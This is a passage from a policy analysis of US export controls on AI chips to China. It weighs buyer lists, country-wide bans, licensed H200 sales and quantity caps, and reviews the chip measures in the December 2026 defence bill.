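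That precedent may make the chip policy look safer than it is. UnionPay had to catch up with a mature service, while Huawei is chasing a company whose best chips double in speed about every year and a half. Huawei also has little trouble finding buyers now. If a memory shortage limits its output, it might not lose any sales this year if China admits more H200s, though the imports could still slow work on its software and make investors more cautious. An import cap that adjusts to domestic supply would therefore serve Beijing better than a complete ban.

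### Did the controls speed up Chinese production?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in 2025 that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. He has a motive to say this because he wants to sell chips in China, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which doesn't share that interest, reaches much the same conclusion.

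The best evidence that the controls have helped China's domestic suppliers comes from factory equipment. Beijing launched its main effort to build a domestic chip industry in 2014 and 2015, and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. Yet through 2021 Chinese factories bought little Chinese equipment, because foreign machines were better. Domestic suppliers had only about 10% to 15% of the market before the controls tightened. CSIS puts their share at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, and at 40% for machines that etch wafers or deposit thin films on them. Chinese factories apparently switched because they risked losing their foreign suppliers, after seven years of subsidies had failed to persuade them.

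Guaranteed demand can be worth as much to chipmakers as subsidies. The $150 billion in subsidies comes to about $12.5 billion a year. Huang values China's AI chip market at $50 billion a year, so Chinese companies would gain the same amount in sales by taking a quarter of that market from Nvidia. Huang has a motive to overstate the market's size, and Chinese companies would earn the money only if they could make the chips. But a company that is sure of its customers can borrow and build factories more easily.

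However, much of this started before October 2022. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in August 2019. Washington began cutting Huawei off from American technology that year, and Brookings traces the company's work on its own chips to that embargo. The 2014 programme aimed for domestic companies to supply 70% of China's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%. CSIS notes that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, but weak demand for phones and computers is a likelier cause than the chip controls, which began only in October.

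CSIS thinks the equipment gains, too, probably come mostly from machines for mature chips, such as the furnaces that the Chinese company Naura sells to SMIC for 28-nanometre production. Those machines help China make chips for cars and appliances but don't enable it to print a good AI processor. American equipment makers still reported rising sales in China, though they told CSIS that sales would have grown much faster if Chinese factories hadn't been replacing their machines.

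The controls have clearly helped Chinese companies sell more AI chips. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which it says are comparable to Nvidia's H20. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers in IDC's data increased their shipments in the first half of 2026. Many of these companies' customers would have bought Nvidia's best products instead if they had been freely available.

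It is much more doubtful that China can make better AI chips than it could have without the controls. Without the controls on equipment and memory, SMIC could buy better tools and Huawei could buy all the high-bandwidth memory it could afford. Nvidia is also improving faster than Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the total computing power of Huawei's output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even as Huawei made more chips.

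Some forecasts for Chinese suppliers are much more optimistic. KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* cites an estimate that they could meet 80% of the country's demand. But companies that can't buy better chips may scale back their plans, so 80% of what they order may be a smaller share of what they would like.

The controls therefore seem to have sped up the switch to Chinese products while slowing improvement in the most advanced ones. That could change if Chinese engineers develop extreme ultraviolet machines that work at production scale, since the lack of them is the tightest limit on Chinese factories. Scientists in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, have reportedly used parts from older ASML machines to build a prototype that produces the right light, but it is still a long way from printing thousands of wafers a week.

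### Buying chips to copy them

A rival designer who buys H200s can study how Nvidia arranged the calculating units, connected the memory and packaged the parts. A laboratory dissolves the casing with acid, removes the chip's layers one at a time and photographs each under an electron microscope. Software then traces the wires and reconstructs the circuits. Cross-sections show the sizes and materials of the transistors, and test programs run on an intact chip show how it handles different tasks.

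The manufacturing process is much harder to recover. Only TSMC and its suppliers know the temperatures, gas mixtures, timings and machine settings that keep defects rare, and a laboratory has to guess most of them.

Even a perfect set of drawings for Nvidia's H200 would be of limited use to SMIC. The H200's processor has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made with 7-nanometre technology, has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre. If SMIC matched that density, the H200's processor would need roughly 1,220 square millimetres, but a standard lithography machine can print at most 858 in one exposure. Chinese engineers would have to divide the design into several dies and redo much of it.

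Copying is a more plausible motive for buying manufacturing equipment, as the reported Shenzhen machine suggests. Its builders had both original parts and former ASML employees.

There is little evidence that Chinese buyers acquire AI chips to copy them. CSET studied military purchase records from 2020 that include a Chinese copy of an American design, but it was an exception. The copy shows that a military supplier was willing to offer one, but not whether the copier worked from a purchased sample, stolen files or the knowledge of former employees.

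None of the more recent purchase notices in the studies of PLA buying lists dissection as the purpose. One or two chips would be enough to dissect, but an order that small could just as easily come from a university department that wants to run a model. Huawei's products also suggest that copying has had limited success, or that Huawei preferred its own approach. Its Ascend chips have a different internal design from Nvidia's and can't run CUDA programs directly, as a true copy could.

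## Choosing whom and what to restrict

American officials can block AI chip sales to named buyers, block sales to a whole country, allow only older chips under licence, or limit how many chips are sold. They have used all four methods together since January 2026. The Entity List bars named organisations, and Blackwell chips remain off limits to every buyer in China. The older H200 needs a licence, and the rule covering it caps sales at half of American shipments.

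| Design | Aim it serves best | Belief about buyers | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-user control | Keeping chips from the PLA | Officials can tell military buyers from civilian ones | Listed buyers use unlisted companies, or rent | Listed organisations keep awarding contracts for restricted chips |
| Country-wide control | Slowing China's most capable AI | Nobody can be sure of a buyer's purpose, and it may change | Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips fill the gap | Smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones, and developers stop complaining of shortages |
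| Licensed sales of older chips | Earning revenue and keeping Chinese firms on American technology | Approved buyers are civilian and will remain so | Buyers make up for age with numbers, or share the chips | Licensed chips turn up with other users, or buyers switch to Huawei anyway |
| Cap on quantity | Limiting China's total computing power | The total matters more than the purpose | The cap is too high, or doesn't cover the main sources of supply | Chinese developers train and serve the largest models without delay |

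### Why lists of buyers leak

In 2022 CSET concluded that end-user controls were "likely insufficient" to keep AI chips from the PLA, partly because the PLA often buys finished AI systems rather than chips. The universities and private companies that build these systems buy American chips for themselves. If an army unit orders a program that finds ships in satellite photographs, the supplier can train it on servers it already owns, so no exporter deals with a military buyer.

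BIS could also add the suppliers to the Entity List, but new ones are easy to create, as the one-employee companies in WireScreen's records show.

A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, says the Commerce Department tried to stop this in 2025 with a rule covering any firm at least half owned by a listed one, but shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate. He also says BIS is on course to add fewer names in 2026 than in any year of the past decade. Stronger enforcement by BIS could therefore reduce some of the leakage, but BIS can't list companies that don't exist yet.

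CSET's evidence dates from 2020, before the country-wide chip controls. Later purchases suggest that those controls don't stop small military orders either. Both kinds of control applied to Northwestern Polytechnical University when it bought its two H200s in October 2026. The country-wide control probably helped double the price. For a laboratory that wants 16 chips, the same markup would come to about $500,000, which a weapons programme could afford.

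### What a country-wide control costs

Nearly all of China's demand for AI chips is probably civilian, so nearly all the buyers that a country-wide control affects are civilian too. The control denies chips to a hospital that wants to run a medical model as well as to a missile laboratory, and the hospital has less reason to pay a smuggler. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for computing power, which gives some idea of the burden.

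CSET opposed a full embargo in 2022 because it would alienate America's partners and endanger the long-term viability of the US chip industry. Even the limits on chip features that CSET preferred would need allied support. The rules BIS introduced that October resemble CSET's proposal in how they treat weaker chips, which remain on sale, but they resemble an embargo on the strongest chips.

So far the damage to American chipmakers looks smaller than CSET feared. At $30,000 each, the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would bring in about $26 billion, or about 6% of what Nvidia's data-centre business earns in a year at its latest quarterly rate. Nvidia has grown enormously while selling little to China, because customers elsewhere have bought nearly everything it can make. If that demand weakened, the lost Chinese sales would matter much more.

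Companies that make chipmaking equipment have more to lose. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ASML, a Dutch company, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. ASML would bear much of the cost of an American security policy, which helps explain why allied governments have been slow to agree to stricter limits.

### Older chips in large numbers

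Licensing only older chips keeps the newest technology out of China, but 3.54 H200s can do as many calculations as one B300. The H200s use more electricity and need more links between them, though China has plenty of electricity. Licensing only older chips is therefore a weak limit on China's computing power unless the government also limits the number sold.

Khawam (2026) estimates in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the H200 rule caps sales at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly twice what Chinese factories would produce in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is higher, at about 249,000 B300-equivalents, which equals about 880,000 H200s. By either estimate, sales up to the cap would add at least roughly as much computing power as Huawei supplies.

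If the cap's purpose is to restrain Chinese AI, it is also tied to the wrong quantity, because it rises whenever American customers buy more of the same chip, regardless of what China already has. American orders are a poor guide to how much computing power China could safely have, though tying the cap to them makes sense as protection for American buyers, who might otherwise have to wait for chips.

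A cap on each buyer has a similar weakness. BIS reportedly let each company buy up to 75,000 chips. Training a model the size of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 would take about 79 days on 10,000 H200s and less than 11 days on 75,000. Even if Washington licensed only 110,000 H200s a year and divided them equally among ten companies, each would get 11,000, enough to train a model of that size in about 72 days. The companies would have far fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers, so this tighter cap would slow them, but it would not stop them from training any particular model.

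### If one chip in a thousand goes astray

If American companies sold 880,000 H200s to civilian firms in China and those firms passed on 0.1% of them, unauthorised users would get 880 chips.

The PLA could make good use of 880 H200s. They would be enough to fill 55 requests like the one for 16 H100s that a military laboratory published in May 2025, or to run a 70-billion-parameter model for about 54,000 people at once. But they would add almost nothing to China's national computing capacity. They equal about 249 B300s, or 0.08% of the roughly 311,000 B300-equivalents that Chinese chipmakers might supply in 2026, and they would need about two and a half years to train a model the size of GLM-5.5.

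The other 879,120 chips may never reach the military, but they add about 80% to what Chinese chipmakers supply. A government that worries mainly about China's most capable AI should therefore care far more about honest buyers than dishonest ones.

Changing the assumptions separates the two aims.

| Policy and outcome | Chips that reach military users | Computing power added, compared with Chinese chipmakers' supply |
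|---|---|---|
| Sell 880,000; buyers pass on 0.1% | 880 | 80% |
| Sell 880,000; buyers pass on none | 0 | 80% |
| Sell 100,000; buyers pass on 1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| Sell none; smugglers bring in 5,000 and sell a tenth to military users | 500 | 0.5% |

Perfect checks on sales of 880,000 chips would keep all of them from the PLA but would not restrain civilian training. A complete ban with a little smuggling would restrain training very effectively, but 500 chips would still reach the PLA. Cutting sales from 880,000 to 100,000 could leave the PLA with slightly more chips if the shortage raised the price and led more buyers to resell.

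These rates are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured the real ones. Actual smuggling is probably much larger than in the last row. Epoch estimates nearly a hundred times as many chips for 2025, which would be enough to undermine both aims.

A diversion rate of 0.1% would also be very hard to detect. If inspectors asked to see 30 chips at random, they would have only a 3% chance of finding one missing (1 − 0.999³⁰). For a 95% chance, they would have to ask for about 3,000. Even a check that large wouldn't catch a company that kept all its chips and rented 0.1% of their time to a defence contractor.

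### The case for tighter controls

Feith worked on technology and national security at the White House and is now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He told senators in June 2026 that computing power was likely to decide the AI competition, and that China has engineers and energy but not enough good chips. He said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. On this view, selling China Nvidia's H200s eases the one shortage it can't quickly fix by itself.

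Feith also answers the objection that controls drive China to become self-reliant. He points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls on those industries, and argues that Beijing would have pursued its own chips anyway. He is probably right about Beijing's intentions, but the growth of China's equipment suppliers suggests that the controls affected how quickly China acted on them.

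He goes further and argues that looser controls would subsidise Chinese chipmaking. This is plausible for factory equipment, which Chinese companies could use to make better chips, but doubtful for finished chips, because an imported H200 may take a sale from Huawei.

Chris McGuire, who served on the National Security Council under President Biden, rejects the H200 rule. According to Khawam, McGuire thinks no policy on chip sales to China can be permissive, workable, enforceable and safe at the same time, and he wants to prohibit all AI chip exports to China. A permissive policy has to rely on promises about who will use the chips. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, see the same weakness, because buyers can move chips once they are inside China and American officials can't freely enter Chinese data centres to count them.

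McGuire's argument shows why licensed sales are risky, but a ban can't be fully enforced either. Military buyers obtained or sought restricted chips throughout the years when BIS refused nearly all sales. The strongest reason for a ban is that it keeps hundreds of thousands of chips out of civilian data centres, and smugglers would struggle to replace that many.

McFaul and Bresnick of CSET argue that slowing civilian developers also slows the PLA. If they are right, the country-wide control serves a military purpose even when every buyer is honest about how it will use the chips.

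### The case for looser controls

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that the case for chip export controls depends on how fast AI is improving. If a few more years of progress could produce AI that far surpasses people, delaying China for those years could give the United States a permanent advantage. If progress has levelled off, the controls exclude American companies from the world's largest chip market for little benefit, and Chinese suppliers take their place. The article, published in February, argued that progress had levelled off.

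The American models released in November and the growing output of OpenAI's research agents contradict that premise. The article's reasoning therefore now supports tighter controls than the article favoured.

Critics of the controls can also point out that the United States has gained only a short lead from its very large advantage in computing power. This argument doesn't require a plateau and is better than the one that does, though it could fail if AI agents make computing power more valuable in research.

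David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when the H200 policy changed, argued that the United States has more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips. He also said strict controls had helped Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon gain customers. IDC's figures support his claim about customers. His argument about leverage is weaker because it requires Beijing to let Chinese firms depend on American chips, and Beijing has resisted both the H20 and the H200. McGuire called this reluctance "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" early in 2026, but Beijing's restrictions were still in place that autumn.

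Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a narrower position. Speaking about older Nvidia chips on 20 November 2026, four days after BIS filed its new limits on remote access, he said "the proper chip restrictions are in place," according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He was therefore defending both licensed sales and tighter control of the newest chips, rather than free trade. He had also complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed.

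Nvidia told ABC News that its H200 shipments were legal, limited in number and subject to strict conditions. The known deliveries support the claim that numbers were limited. But legal sales can still strengthen Chinese AI, so Nvidia's defence does not address Feith's criticism.

### Disagreements about facts and about aims

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. Feith relied on the Institute for Progress's forecast of Huawei's 2026 output, which is well below Epoch's. If Epoch is right, an H200 is worth less to China than Feith supposes, and banning it has less effect. Counting the finished Ascend chips in Chinese data centres would help resolve this. Investigators could also test whether the H200 conditions work by tracing a large random sample of the H200s already delivered.

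Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had all the facts. Sacks and Feith both want American technology to dominate, but Sacks emphasises selling chips, while Feith emphasises selling the products and services that run on them. Sacks judges the policy partly by whether Chinese developers use American chips. Feith thinks this measures the wrong market, because Chinese companies with more Nvidia chips can build better models and cloud services and sell them around the world in competition with American ones.

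People also weigh costs to civilians differently. An official who cares only about the PLA might prefer narrower controls because chip shortages harm Chinese hospitals and universities, but one who wants to slow the whole Chinese AI industry wants those shortages. American voters seem to give security more weight than sales. In a Reagan Institute survey, 57% supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The question was about the most advanced chips, so we can infer little from it about support for selling the H200.

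Many participants have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD earn more if China can buy their chips, and a 25% duty on $26 billion of sales would raise about $6.6 billion for the Treasury. American AI developers benefit from restrictions, because Chinese rivals with fewer chips are weaker competitors. Khawam makes this point about Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Huawei benefits from any American rule that removes Nvidia from the Chinese market.

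Some advocates also have reputations to defend. McGuire worked for the administration that introduced the country-wide controls, and Sacks and Bessent worked for the one that relaxed them. This doesn't mean they are wrong, but it is a good reason to trust shipment records and test results more than advocates' assurances.

### What Congress is choosing

Congress is close to writing some of these choices into law. The annual defence bill, whose text House negotiators released on 8 December 2026, includes three chip measures (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

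| Measure | What it would do | Design it follows | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China | A cap that moves with American demand | Passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the previous defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Country-wide control for the newest chips, licensed sales for older ones | In the defence bill |
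| Chip Security Act | Require location checks or inventory monitoring | Enforcement, whichever design applies | In the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and press allies to do the same | Country-wide control on equipment | In the defence bill |

The GAIN AI Act would have let American customers buy scarce chips first, leaving China only the surplus. Its effect on Chinese AI would therefore have depended on American demand, and it had little to do with the PLA. Khawam says negotiators dropped the act after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, told Jensen Huang in December that Nvidia had spent $5 million to defeat it. The H200 rule later adopted part of the idea and requires exporters to certify that Chinese sales won't delay American orders.

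The AI OVERWATCH Act is more ambitious. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Khawam describes how it sorts chips by processing performance and memory speed:

- The Commerce Department would have to refuse every application to send China a chip more powerful than the H200. It would also have to refuse any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the lower limits, so Nvidia couldn't design another product to fit just under the ban, as it did with the H20.
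- For the H200 and similar existing chips, the department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before granting a licence. Congress could then pass a resolution to block the sale.

Congress copied the notification procedure from its oversight of arms sales, and its record there suggests it would rarely stop a shipment. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, but none has blocked a sale, largely because the president can veto them. Khawam thinks the earlier stage matters more, when officials consult committees privately and sometimes withdraw a sale that would cause trouble. He doubts an administration opposed to the policy would cooperate in the same way.

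The act would still make licensing more visible. The public learned only in November which sales BIS had approved by May. With a notification rule, members of Congress would have known about each licence a month before BIS granted it and could have asked why a buyer needed 75,000 chips.

Negotiators appear to have softened the act since January. The committee's version banned Blackwell sales for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026), while McGuire says the December text bans them for 18 months. The January version would also have cancelled existing H200 licences and frozen new ones until the administration gave Congress an AI strategy. Neither Faisal nor Shepardson and Freifeld mention those provisions in the December bill, so they may not have survived. The bill does require the Commerce Department to license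 remote access to AI chips. That would put the principle of the November rule into law, even though the bill does not include the separate Remote Access Security Act.

The MATCH Act applies the country-wide approach to the machines that make chips. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days to align their controls before the United States could act through its authority over products that use American technology. Negotiators also softened this measure, which would now require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier draft would have banned that work outright.

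This measure could matter more in the long run than the limits on chips, because a chip supplies computing power for a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones. Of the three measures, it also depends most on other governments. Beijing denounced all three in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could retaliate against Dutch or Japanese companies as easily as against American ones.

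The House could vote within days, but the Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill. Darrell West of Brookings expects President Trump to sign it because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures are much more likely to pass as part of one than on their own.

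If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the Blackwell ban will last until about June 2028. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the best American chips will be about twice as fast by then. Blackwell will be an older chip, and Nvidia will be able to use the same argument that won approval for the H200.
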